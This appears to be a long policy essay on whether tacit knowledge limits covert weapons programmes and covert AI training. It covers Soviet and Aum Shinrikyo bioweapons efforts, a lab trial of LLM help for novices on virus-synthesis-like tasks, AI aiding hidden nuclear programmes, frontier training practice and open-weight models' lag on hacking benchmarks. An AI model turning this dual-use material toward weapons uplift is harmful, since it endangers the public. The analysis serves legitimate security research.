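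People who run a covert programme have to put avoiding detection first, so they limit each worker to the information their task requires, a practice called compartmentalisation. A scientist may be stuck on a problem that a colleague elsewhere in the programme has already solved, but neither knows that the other exists. Managers also choose staff they trust not to talk, who may not be the most competent. Frightened staff hide their failures, and an incompetent manager can use secrecy to hide his own. Putting laboratories far apart makes them harder to find but prevents people from working side by side.

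The Soviet Union had the largest programme of this kind. When it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, in 1972, it was massively expanding its programme, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* reports nearly 50 institutes and production plants working under civilian cover, besides five military facilities. Some were thousands of kilometres apart.

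Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says the state wasted much of this effort. Planners rewarded staff for following the correct procedure, and some staff faked results. The KGB and the Communist Party had representatives in every facility. One institute's progress often did not benefit the others. She says the programme started 20 years before the American one but had achieved only about as much by the 1960s. In its last two decades, when it was breaking the treaty, it failed to turn genetically engineered microbes into weapons despite enormous spending.

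Covertness can explain only part of that failure. Genetic engineering was a new and harder goal, so the staff might have struggled even if the work had been legal. The sites were also not completely separated. *Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, records that the military and civilian-cover networks shared some staff and technology.

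The programme was also dangerous. Lynn Eden, who introduces the roundtable, cites a press report that it produced hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria. Hymans, another reviewer, writes that an accidental anthrax leak from a facility in Sverdlovsk in 1979 might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing towards the city. An army wants a weapon that hits a chosen target and spares its own troops, and Hymans worries that someone who only wants to kill many people could manage with much less. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that the leaked anthrax was still under development. She counts something as a working weapon only if its makers can deliver it and cause mass casualties. By that test, the United States and the Soviet Union succeeded, while Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo failed. She clarifies what she means by failure but does not really answer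 Hymans's worry.

Iraq's biological programme began with a reasonably strong group of scientists, but the regime soon replaced many of them with Ba'ath Party loyalists. Others were experts in the wrong subject, such as cancer. In South Africa, a dentist ran one of the facilities because he was loyal to the programme's director.

Hymans asks how the Soviet programme achieved anything if its organisation was as bad as she describes. He suggests that its size and fragmentation protected its scientists because Moscow could not interfere everywhere, whereas Iraqi scientists, in a small programme, could not avoid Saddam's interference. She answers that Soviet scientists were far from free, and credits the successes to a few directors and politicians who worked around the system. She also notes that Wouter Basson, the director of South Africa's programme, had complete freedom and used it to enrich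 himself.

The American programme is a useful check on the argument about covertness, because no treaty forced the United States to hide it. After almost three decades the country could research, produce and test biological weapons, but it had none that suited its armed forces. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley blames poor coordination, repeated reorganisation and low priority. Bad organisation can therefore cripple a programme that isn't covert, and dictators tend to promote loyalists in every kind of project. When a podcast interviewer worried that the next covert programme might have a better manager, she answered that even a good manager who must hide the work has to value loyalty over competence. That seems right, but none of her cases tests it, because no well-run state in her sample had to hide its programme because of a treaty.

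### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had also tried to make biological weapons. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, stresses that it failed to make one that could cause mass casualties, despite impressive resources, dedicated staff and strong motivation. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says the group had enough money and stability to operate more like a state than like most terrorist groups.

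She says that, despite the sect's money, its biological weapons staff had no relevant expertise, and the head of the work had studied a different area of biology. The sect then moved its operations from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security reasons and lost some of the know-how it had built up.

The sect made both chemical and biological weapons under the same leader and with the same need for secrecy, so the difference between the two efforts suggests that biology itself was part of the problem. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary who led a study of the sect, drew that conclusion, saying in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) that a properly trained person can make a chemical weapon by following a recipe, whereas biology takes "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria". The comparison isn't clean, because different people worked on each kind of weapon. *Aum Shinrikyo*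 (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), which drew on insiders, describes difficulties with both.

Bleek found in *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts* that failure did not deter the sect. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, even wondered whether Americans were calling biological weapons easy to make to trick terrorists into wasting their time. Al-Qaeda's deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, said his group had become interested because its enemies kept saying such weapons were easy to make.

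Montgomery, who also reviewed the book, asks whether governments should let such groups waste their effort. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks they should not, because a group left alone gets the stability and time it needs to learn. The Soviet Union and the United States eventually built biological weapons. If she is right, a lack of skill delays a group most when someone keeps interrupting its work.

### Kits, services and deskilling

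All these programmes date from the twentieth century, and many writers think biology has become much easier since. They argue that companies are deskilling it by selling kits, services and machines that do what once took an expert, as they did with PCR. Eden points to machines that build DNA automatically, attempts to standardise biological parts, and CRISPR, a gene-editing tool introduced in 2012. A sympathetic reader's *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the book a valuable corrective to the belief that such weapons are trivially easy to make, but adds the proviso "given current technology".

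Kathleen Vogel, who has often worked with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, replies that such predictions look only at the technology and ignore the people and places it needs. She had applied her own approach to the Soviet programme in *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, where she used the sociology of science to ask how weapons skills might spread abroad.

Her best-known example concerns a New York laboratory that synthesised poliovirus in the early 2000s. Much of the work depended on one preparatory step that universities teach openly. A Belgian researcher spent about a year in New York learning the step and could do it there, but he failed when he went home. His colleagues suspected some difference in local conditions that they could not measure. The New York laboratory also sometimes failed at it.

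Ben Ouagrham-Gormley similarly notes that scientists' online forums are full of questions about kits that don't work, and that a solution from one laboratory often fails in another. A former student of hers found that even a PCR machine automates only one part of the job. When a kit fails, experienced users can work out why, but novices cannot tell whether they made a mistake or the kit was faulty.

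These examples show that kits and machines have not removed the need for skill, but the amount needed may have fallen. Even a kit that often fails can let many more people do a job. Vogel's case also concerns one demanding step more than twenty years ago. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects to the assumption that each new tool removes all the barriers at once, but she does not claim that they are permanent. She wants analysts to ask how much a tool helps a particular group of users.

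### An AI assistant instead of a teacher

AI assistants could weaken the argument in a way that kits do not, because a learner can describe what has gone wrong and get some of the relational knowledge that instructions leave out. They cannot train the learner's hands, though. When an interviewer asked Ben Ouagrham-Gormley about an automated helper that could look at a novice's cells and say whether they were healthy, she doubted that a machine could capture that kind of judgment.

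Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested such assistants in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. Participants had to work out for themselves which methods and materials to use. They had no teacher and could not message anyone for help, so their situation was a little like that of an isolated programme.

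The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

| Measure | With AI | Internet only |
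|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks: researchers' assumption when planning | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| All three core tasks: forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| All three core tasks: actual result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Growing human cells, one of the core tasks: actual result | 68.8% | 55.3% |

AI made no detectable difference to the main outcome. But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

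The other results lean towards a small benefit. More people in the AI group succeeded at four of the five tasks, although the differences were not statistically significant. The AI group also grew human cells successfully about six days sooner on average, and a larger share of them got through 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. After the trial, the researchers combined all the tasks in a statistical model that they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no effect and some reduction in success, though the estimated probability of some benefit was about 85 percent.

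AI helped most when participants needed step-by-step instructions and least with a task that required it to analyse genetic sequences. On that task the models often gave wrong answers that novices could not recognise as wrong. People who used AI more, or uploaded more pictures to it, did no better at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, the group with AI came to see it as less helpful, while the group without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

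The trial also raises a problem for Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument. More than half of the people without AI managed to grow cells, which experts had expected to be hard without a mentor because it depends on clean technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Video seems to teach some of what people usually learn by standing next to an expert. Like kits, it should help least with skills that only weapons makers use.

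Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. Most of the models in the trial were already available in June 2025, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available only in its later weeks, so by October 2026 all of them were more than a year old. The researchers note that newer specialised tools make fewer mistakes with genetic sequences, which was one of the main weaknesses. But the real job could be harder than the trial suggests, because participants did not have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one project.

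The trial also does not show how much AI would help a state's trained staff. A trained biologist can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, so the benefit might be much larger, as some studies of researchers working with AI suggest. It might also be smaller for experts who already know most of what a model could provide. In a compartmentalised programme, an assistant might partly replace the colleagues whom a scientist isn't allowed to consult, but a model trained on public material could not provide what those colleagues had discovered in secret.

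### AI and hidden nuclear programmes

The political scientists Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, argue that AI may help states hide nuclear programmes faster than it helps others find them. They expect AI models to replace some of the skilled people a weapons programme needs and to guide less experienced staff through work that now depends on tacit knowledge. Companies do not want to help bomb makers, but they have good commercial reasons to make their models better at mathematics, engineering and science.

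AI also helps inspectors by searching satellite images and trade records for signs of secret work. But Allison and Herzog think governments and international agencies adopt new tools slowly and usually after a crisis. For example, the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991 led to wider powers for IAEA inspectors.

They express the contest as an index, calculated as the ability to hide a programme minus the ability to detect one. Detection starts at 50 and hiding at 20, so the index begins at −30 and detectors have the advantage. They assume that the ability to hide rises quickly and smoothly before levelling off, while detection improves in occasional jumps. If the index rises above zero, a secret programme is more likely to succeed than to be found.

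The index's starting values and growth rates are assumptions, and Allison and Herzog say it is meant to organise thinking rather than predict anything. Whether AI is gaining on detection depends mostly on how well it can substitute for experienced people. Montgomery doubts that weak states will absorb AI any better than they absorbed earlier nuclear technology. Allison and Herzog reply that AI is a general commercial product, so most states will already have people who use it well, just as Ukraine's drone-racing hobbyists became the core of its military drone force.

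The drone racers, however, already knew how to fly drones, which was the skill the army needed. Someone who is good at using an AI model still has to learn to build a centrifuge or a weapon, and the novices in the Hong trial mostly failed even though they had been trained to use AI. Engineers with relevant experience would probably do better, so AI may help most in states that already have the institutions and trained staff that Libya lacked.

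Even those states cannot get enriched uranium or plutonium from advice, and the plants that make them are still the easiest part of a programme to detect. Allison and Herzog point out that the last stage, assembling the weapon, can be done in small laboratories that outsiders are unlikely to notice. Inspectors would therefore find it harder to counter AI help with assembly than with enrichment.

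## What know-how frontier AI training requires

A large language model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pre-training, the model, running on thousands of chips, works through trillions of short pieces of text, called tokens. It predicts each next token, and software adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the predictions. Engineers call the average error the loss, and they hope it falls smoothly for weeks or months. Post-training then turns a model that can only continue a text into one that follows instructions and solves problems.

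All of this happens on computers, so it needs no manual skill like the feel for growing bacteria. Logs can also record nearly everything the engineers do. Any tacit knowledge in AI training must be closer to what warhead designers called judgment, a sense of what to try and which results to believe.

The leading companies keep many of their methods secret, so the best evidence comes from teams that publish theirs. Meta did so in 2022, and more recently so have the Allen Institute for AI, Hugging Face, and Marin, a project that began at Stanford University and now belongs to the non-profit Open Athena. These teams don't work at the frontier. Feuer (2026), in *Post-Training in the Open*, puts Marin's Snowball model nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of its size, meaning models whose trained parameters anyone can download. The largest companies may have met problems that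 these teams have not.

### Choosing and cleaning the data

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) is a long account of how the company trained SmolLM3, a small model with 3 billion parameters. Its staff think that the choice of data affects the result most, and that intuition is a poor guide to it. For example, even a huge archive of scientific papers can make a small model worse, because the papers are specialised and written in a style unlike most text.

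A newcomer can now get a great deal of this from public sources. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute's report on its latest models, came with all the training data and the software used to filter and deduplicate it. Companies mostly withhold their data mixes. Buck, in *How useful is the information you get*, a post for the AI safety group Redwood Research, notes that even those that release open-weight models do so, though he doubts that this matters much. A data mix counts as a secret rather than tacit knowledge, because anyone who obtained a rival's list and files could use them.

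Knowing how to notice problems in the data is harder to write down. In 2025 Marin was finishing a 32-billion-parameter model that did well on most tests but scored about 22 points below the weakest comparable model on a standard set of school maths problems. The team found that one of its public maths collections contained the test questions. It had already corrected the software that prepared the collection, but an old copy of the data was still on its computers. Seeing the questions in training would normally raise a model's score, but here it lowered the score because the model had learned the questions in one layout and the test used another.

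The same stage of training had a second fault. The loss on the training data suddenly moved to a new level and stayed there, while the loss on separate test text did not change. This strengthened the engineers' existing suspicion that their method of shuffling the data was putting similar documents together. They threw the stage away, changed the shuffle and the maths data, and ran it again. Anyone can now copy the better shuffle from Marin's public code, so it is no longer a barrier, but the suspicion came from people who had a feeling for what a normal loss curve looks like.

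### Small runs that predict large ones

No one can afford to train a very large model several times to compare designs. Engineers therefore test each change on small models and apply the changes that work best to larger ones. Meta's post about an earlier model, *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*, says that these experiments can use ten times as much computing as the final run.

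Yi Tay trained language models at Google before he helped found a start-up called Reka. In *Training great LLMs entirely from ground up in the wilderness* (2024), he describes the systematic method as training models of 1, 8, 64 and 300 billion parameters in turn, carrying the best settings forward to the next size. Reka had far too few chips for this, so its staff changed many things at once in a few trials and relied on "gut feeling and instinct", which he says they had built up in earlier jobs. By his account, the company matched some well-known models, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5, in less than a year.

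So experience and computing power can partly replace each other. Good intuition reduces the number of trials needed, while someone with enough chips can find by trial what an experienced person would have guessed. Carrigan made a similar point about experienced weapons staff.

Predicting how a large model will perform has also become more of a written method. Researchers fit curves, called scaling laws, to the results of small models and extend them to large ones. Hall (2026) says in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that Marin's curves predict the performance of models 300 times larger to within 0.2 percent. A model with 129 billion parameters finished within 1 percent of the loss that the team had predicted. Imbue, a start-up that trained a model with 70 billion parameters, also reports that small-scale experiments reliably predicted how larger models would perform. Open Athena, a non-profit,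 announced in *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) that it had published a predicted score for its largest model about three months before training was due to end.

The teams reported these figures themselves, from runs that went smoothly. The curves don't predict whether a run will break down. Marin's engineers had seen a smaller model and a trial of a larger one train without problems, so they expected the 32-billion-parameter model to do the same, but it ran into trouble.

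### Setting the recipe

The recipe is the model's internal design and the settings that control how it learns. Few teams invent their own. Hugging Face points out that Alibaba's first Qwen models started from the design of Meta's Llama, and that the Chinese model Kimi K2 started from DeepSeek's. A team that borrows a proven design also benefits from years of fixes made by others. The leading companies withhold their newest changes, but much of what they build on is public.

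A team that borrows a design may not know which small changes to it are dangerous. Marin used a common design for its 32-billion-parameter model, and the loss occasionally began to spike. The team shared its results publicly as it worked and asked for advice. Some outsiders said the run was doomed, while others thought the spikes looked acceptable. The team added a safeguard suggested by a researcher from the Olmo project, along with several others, but after 80,000 training steps the spikes had become uncontrollable. Rebuilding part of the saved state and switching to a different learning method both failed.

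The Marin team ended the spikes by adding QK-norm, a small design change that keeps certain internal values within bounds. Researchers at Olmo and Google DeepMind had already reported that it helped, and the team had considered using it at the start. The team admits to some "hubris" after its success with a smaller model. The knowledge it needed was explicit and public, and its engineers were even in touch with people who had it, but they did not know that they would need it.

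Other parts of the recipe have moved from judgment to arithmetic. One of the most important settings is the learning rate, which determines how far each update moves the parameters. When Meta trained OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion parameters, engineers lowered the rate by hand whenever the run became unstable. Marin now calculates it. Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, gives this formula for one of the project's two main learning methods:

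learning rate = 0.0876 × T^−0.346 × H^−0.345 × √B

T is the length of the run in tokens, H is the width of the model and B is the number of tokens in each step. Making the run eight times as long roughly halves the recommended learning rate, and putting four times as many tokens in each step doubles it. The constants come from Marin's own experiments, so a team with a different design would probably have to fit its own. But the formula lets a newcomer skip much of what Meta's engineers had to do by feel.

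A published recipe may not show which of its parts matter. *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital*, an article on the technology news site *The Decoder*, describes how the start-up Arcee trained a model that divides its work among 256 sub-networks. In early runs some of the sub-networks stopped receiving any work, and the model stopped improving. Arcee traced the problem to the standard balancing method and designed a better one, but it was short of time and introduced five other safeguards along with it. The final run, which took 33 days on 2,048 chips and cost about $20 million, had no sudden jumps in loss. Others can copy all six measures, but the run's success does not show how many of them are needed. The laser builders whom Collins studied had the same difficulty with the shape of their electrodes.

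### Keeping thousands of chips working

A large training run uses so many machines that some are always about to fail. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta trained OPT-175B on 992 specialised chips over about two months. Hardware failures forced the team to restart the run by hand at least 35 times and to take more than 100 machines out of use. The team estimates that the system restarted itself at least 70 more times. For each manual restart, engineers stopped the run, tested the machines, removed any that seemed faulty and went back to the last saved copy of the model.

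The learning process also broke down repeatedly. When the loss shot up, the engineers returned to an earlier saved copy of the model and lowered the learning rate. They learned to judge which copies they could restart from by watching two warning signs in the model's internal values. They tried a simpler learning method, but progress stalled and they changed back. They also replaced part of the underlying software during the run.

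Meta released the logbook of all this, along with its code, hoping to give newcomers a view behind the scenes. Most of what the logbook records was relational tacit knowledge, which the team took the trouble to write down. *Tacit* here means tacit in 2021 to people outside a few companies.

Tay's experience of chips was different, because he went from Google, which had solved the problem, to suppliers that had not. At Google, colleagues once accidentally left a model training for a month, and it never failed. After leaving, he rented groups of chips from several companies and called the result a "hardware lottery". Some worked tolerably, while others failed every few hours because of bad cables or faulty chips. One provider's storage was so slow that saving the model could fail, and some providers accidentally deleted saved copies. His team wrote its own monitoring tools and installed its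 own file system.

He had trained large models at Google for years without learning how to keep unreliable machines running, because a dedicated hardware team did it for him. With the same skills, he had a much harder time outside Google, as one would expect if part of the know-how belonged to the organisation and its equipment. In *Returning to Google DeepMind*, a post he wrote after a year and a half away, he named infrastructure outside Google among the main technical things he had learned.

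Newcomers can now get much more help with this step than Tay could. In *Production Pre-Training at Scale*, Foreman, Nichols and colleagues (2026) report on models they trained on American government supercomputers. They assume that "at scale, failure is the default", and their software can restart a whole job, a machine or a single process. Argonne National Laboratory (2026) teaches automatic restarts in a course for people who know supercomputers but may never have trained a language model. Hugging Face has published a free manual on dividing the work among many chips, drawn from more than 4,000 experiments on up to 512 of them, according to The Decoder's *Hugging Face explains how train large AI models in the "Ultra-Scale Playbook"*.

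A team can also rent reliable hardware and software, much as a laboratory can buy a PCR machine. *Training Marin 32B* (Google Open Source Blog, 2025) reports that on most days one person kept Marin's 32-billion-parameter run going, and credits the stability of Google's chips and software. Google has an interest in saying so, since it rents them out, but the public logs do show a tiny team changing hardware more than once mid-run. By September 2026 Marin had ten full-time staff, and Hall described the first weeks of its 535-billion-parameter run as going "almost boringly well". Dial reports that the run finished on 5 November, almost four weeks ahead of schedule.

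### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, such as solving maths problems or repairing software. A program, another model or a person scores each attempt, and training makes the approaches that scored well more likely. Developers use this step to produce models that reason at length before they answer.

Reinforcement learning is also the least public step. Feuer writes that open software for it is immature compared with what the leading companies use, and that very little good training material is available. Other new companies have bought private datasets from brokers and hired large engineering teams to build their own software. Marin worked in the open and reached roughly the quality of OpenAI's open-weight models with Snowball. Olmo 3 also came with its reinforcement learning data, though only for models of 7 and 32 billion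 parameters.

Much of what these teams lack is withheld rather than tacit. A dataset that brokers can sell does not depend on anyone's presence, and a company's private software would be useful to whoever obtained it, though it is unclear how much skill it takes to run that software well. Buck wishes he knew more about how the companies train reasoning models, and he says outsiders know very little about character training, which shapes a model's personality and values. He asks because of safety, so his account doesn't settle whether an engineer could work out the methods without help.

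### Judging the result

A team needs to know how good its model is, but a score on a standard test is less reliable than it looks. The OPT team could not reproduce the published results of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, on one reading test, even when it put the questions to GPT-3 itself. It suspected that OpenAI had set up the test differently. Marin's maths score was much higher when the same model got the questions in a different layout.

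The tests and much of the software for running them are public, including a tool in the Olmo 3 release that checks for test questions in the training data. But companies withhold their early results. For example, according to Buck, OpenAI finished pre-training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. Insiders are not always better judges, though. Buck notes that ChatGPT's success seems to have surprised even the people who built it, so at least some of the missing knowledge did not exist yet.

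### What RAND means by an insight

Security specialists treat know-how as something a rival might steal. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the RAND Corporation by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), defines an algorithmic insight as "novel techniques, methods, or design know-how" that materially improves an AI system. The definition covers both the idea and the code that carries it out, at any stage from pre-training to running the finished model for customers. It leaves out trained parameters, raw data, computing power and general knowledge that is already public. For example, it includes a new way of cleaning data but not the cleaned data.

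They value these insights for increasing effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a gain of roughly threefold each year.

Four of the listed properties affect how hard an insight is to protect, and the last two affect what it is worth to someone else.

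| Property | What it measures | Contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Size | How much there is to copy | A tuning trick that takes a few sentences, or a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code |
| Access | How many staff need it | A small research team, or engineers across the company |
| Medium | Where it exists | Code, documents and slides, or only people's heads |
| Observability | Whether outsiders can infer it from the product | The idea of a reasoning model, or a training trick that leaves no visible trace |
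| Transferability | How easily it works on other models and chips | A general method, or a niche one |
| Shelf life | How long it stays useful and unknown to others | Weeks, or years |

RAND's "medium" category includes insights that may be "just tacit knowledge in experts' minds". Some of this knowledge must be relational, since an expert could pass it on by explaining it. The twenty specialists RAND consulted said that some of the most valuable insights can be passed on this way. The attention mechanism, which is central to modern language models, is small enough to leak in an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. RAND therefore finds no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend.

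This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that know-how will hold back a covert project, since a bomb designer's ten years of experience could not be passed on in a conversation at a party. RAND adds, however, that a stolen recipe is only useful to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out. Marin's trouble with QK-norm suggests that learning when to apply an idea takes longer than learning the idea itself. QK-norm can be explained in a sentence and was freely available, but the team used it only after the run had become unstable and several other remedies had failed.

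### How much is left to hide

Practitioners disagree about how much this second kind of knowledge is worth. Lewis Tunstall, who leads post-training at Hugging Face, argues in his lecture *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs* that "most of the decisions that actually mattered never make it into the final paper". He says readers miss the late-night debugging, the unexplained jumps in loss and the subtle software faults that spoil a run for days. His company's playbook describes training as learning by doing, and says that a team that trains a model every quarter will improve much faster than one that trains a model every year. On this view, the knowledge that matters most is the engineering habits of a few experienced people.

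Buck doubts that AI companies have "that much secret sauce". He points out that open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones, even though their developers had less computing power and worse data. He estimates that working inside a leading company would tell him about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. He says this is close to the median guess of the company staff he has asked.

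Buck was asking what an insider learns that helps to make AI safe, which is a different question from the one that matters for a covert project. He is also a well-connected researcher who hears plenty of gossip, and hearing about a method is not the same as being able to use it. He cautions that developers have probably trained many open-weight models on the output of stronger ones, so those models may be further behind in method than their scores suggest.

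Hugging Face's history is evidence both for and against tacit knowledge as a barrier. Dozens of contributors spent a year on BLOOM, its first large model. The company now thinks two or three people could pre-train a model like Llama 3, though that model was released in 2024 and is already old. Hugging Face was able to write its playbook because the know-how could be put into words, whereas one warhead designer gave up on writing a textbook. But even with its experience, the company restarted training SmolLM3 after the first trillion tokens, and it found that improvements in small tests sometimes vanished at full size.

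The start-ups with the most striking results also had experienced founders. Mira Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer before founding Thinking Machines Lab. Its first language model, Inkling, was the strongest open-weight model from an American company at its release, though it trailed the best Chinese models, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling*. Her team also had a great deal of computing power and used a Chinese open-weight model to generate some of its training data, so experience alone doesn't explain its success.

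None of these projects shows what complete newcomers could do. Tay had trained models at Google, Hugging Face's staff had trained a series of them, and Marin's team had built a smaller model before the one they had trouble with. A fairer test would give a few thousand chips and all the published code, data and logs to good programmers who had never trained a large model, and forbid them to ask anyone for help.

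## How fast AI training know-how spreads between developers

Nobody seems to have run that test. The nearest evidence comes from commercial developers, who differ in how much contact they have with the leading companies. If those companies hold important know-how that others cannot get, their models should outperform rival models trained with the same computing power, rivals should take a long time to catch up, and a company that hires the leaders' staff should improve quickly.

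### How much compute explains

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models that developers released between October 2022 and March 2025. The three MIT researchers wanted to know how much of the difference in test scores came from training compute and how much from the methods of particular companies. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, and corrected them for lucky guesses. They estimated each model's training compute as six times its number of parameters times the number of tokens in its training data. Then they fitted this equation:

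ln(y / (1 − y)) = a + b × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + remainder

Here y is the score as a fraction, C is the training compute and a is a constant. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer, which accounts for gains getting harder as a score nears 100 percent. The period term covers gains all developers made over time. The developer term, which the researchers call "secret sauce", covers whatever makes one company's models consistently better than their compute and date would predict. They estimated it for ten companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, relative to a baseline of small developers. The remainder is specific to the individual model.

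The researchers put b at 0.79, so ten times as much compute would raise a model's score from 50 percent to about 69 percent. They could convert each of the other terms into a multiple of compute by dividing it by b and raising ten to the result. Models from the last of their three periods had an advantage of 0.69 over models from the first, and 10^(0.69/0.79) is about 7.5. A developer in early 2023 would therefore have needed about 7.5 times as much compute to match a comparable model of late 2024.

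Differences between developers explained 14 to 18 percent of the variation in scores, and up to 34 percent when the researchers analysed the major companies' large and small models separately. Compute explained 32 percent across all models and 45 percent among the major companies. Shared progress explained 3 to 10 percent. The individual model accounted for the remaining 32 to 47 percent.

Compute mattered far more at the frontier. The best model in the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best in the last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which used about 5,000 times as much compute. The researchers estimate that compute accounted for 77 percent of Llama 2's performance and 88 percent of GPT-4.5's. The table shows how much each source contributed to the improvement between those two models, in the units of the equation. It does the same for two small models with similar scores, Google's Flan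 UL2 and Nvidia's Minitron 4B.

| Source of the change | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Flan UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 30.2% to 84.6% | 16.6% to 18.0% |
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total change, after rounding | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Extra compute alone would have raised the frontier score by more than the actual increase. But Minitron matched Flan UL2 with a fiftieth of the compute, and its developer's own methods contributed about as much to that reduction as shared progress did. Know-how could therefore help a government a lot if it only wanted a model as good as last year's, but it would mainly need chips to lead.

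The ranking of developers is odd if the developer term is supposed to identify the companies with the deepest expertise. Nvidia and Microsoft ranked highest, at about 60 times the efficiency of small developers. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were roughly 9 to 13 times, and DeepSeek's was 2.3 times, but all four were too uncertain to distinguish these companies reliably from small developers.

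Efficiency also varied widely within companies. With the effects of company and period removed, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as models at the 10th. If a company's advantage were skill that its staff carried from one project to the next, its models should be more alike. Some of the spread must come from errors in the compute figures, which for the leading closed models are outsiders' estimates, and some from models built for different purposes. The equation also gives each company one fixed level of skill for the whole two and a half years, so any improvement by a team would count as variation between its models.

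### Why the developer term does not measure tacit knowledge

Mertens and colleagues suggest that a company's secret sauce might include not only engineering skill but also better datasets, fine-tuning strategies and teacher models (stronger models whose output a developer uses for training). Datasets, at least, are withheld knowledge rather than tacit knowledge. Some of the advantage may also not reflect general ability. On a separate maths test, the spread within companies rose from 41-fold to 186-fold, and the researchers suspect that some developers had trained specifically for maths.

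The comparison with small developers is also less informative than it sounds. Most of the sample comes from a public leaderboard on which 770 models were versions of 211 base models. When someone adjusted an existing model, the researchers counted the compute used for the original as the new version's. Many of the small developers in the study had therefore started from a working model and did not need to know how to train one.

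In other ways the study may understate how much know-how matters. A company that uses 5,000 times as much compute needs engineers who can keep thousands of chips running for weeks, but the equation attributes the whole gain to compute. Training runs that collapsed never reached a leaderboard, so the sample leaves out inexperienced teams that failed, just as Kemp's list of centrifuge programmes probably leaves out some that never worked.

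The data also stop in March 2025, which is old for this field, and they exclude ten reasoning models because the researchers could not count the compute such models use while answering. When the researchers included those models, the shares for the whole sample did not change, but progress at the frontier depended somewhat less on compute. Companies have since come to rely heavily on reinforcement learning, the training step they publish least about, so the developer term could be larger today.

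### How long open-weight models take to catch up

Another measure of how fast know-how spreads is how long the leading developers stay ahead. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index of capability. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers found the most recent date on which the world's best model was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. On average, that date was four months earlier. The best open-weight model trailed the world's best model by an average of 8 points on the index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

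The measured lag depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch's researchers recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results and treated the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of those samples. When they required the open model's actual score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. Their earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

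*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the British government's AI Security Institute published in July 2026, compares the hacking ability of open-weight and closed models. The institute gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

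The testers also ran the models through longer exercises, including a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In that attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier, and V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was not among the best even at its release. AISI considers the longer exercises weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. For most of 2025, it had measured a lag of six to ten months.

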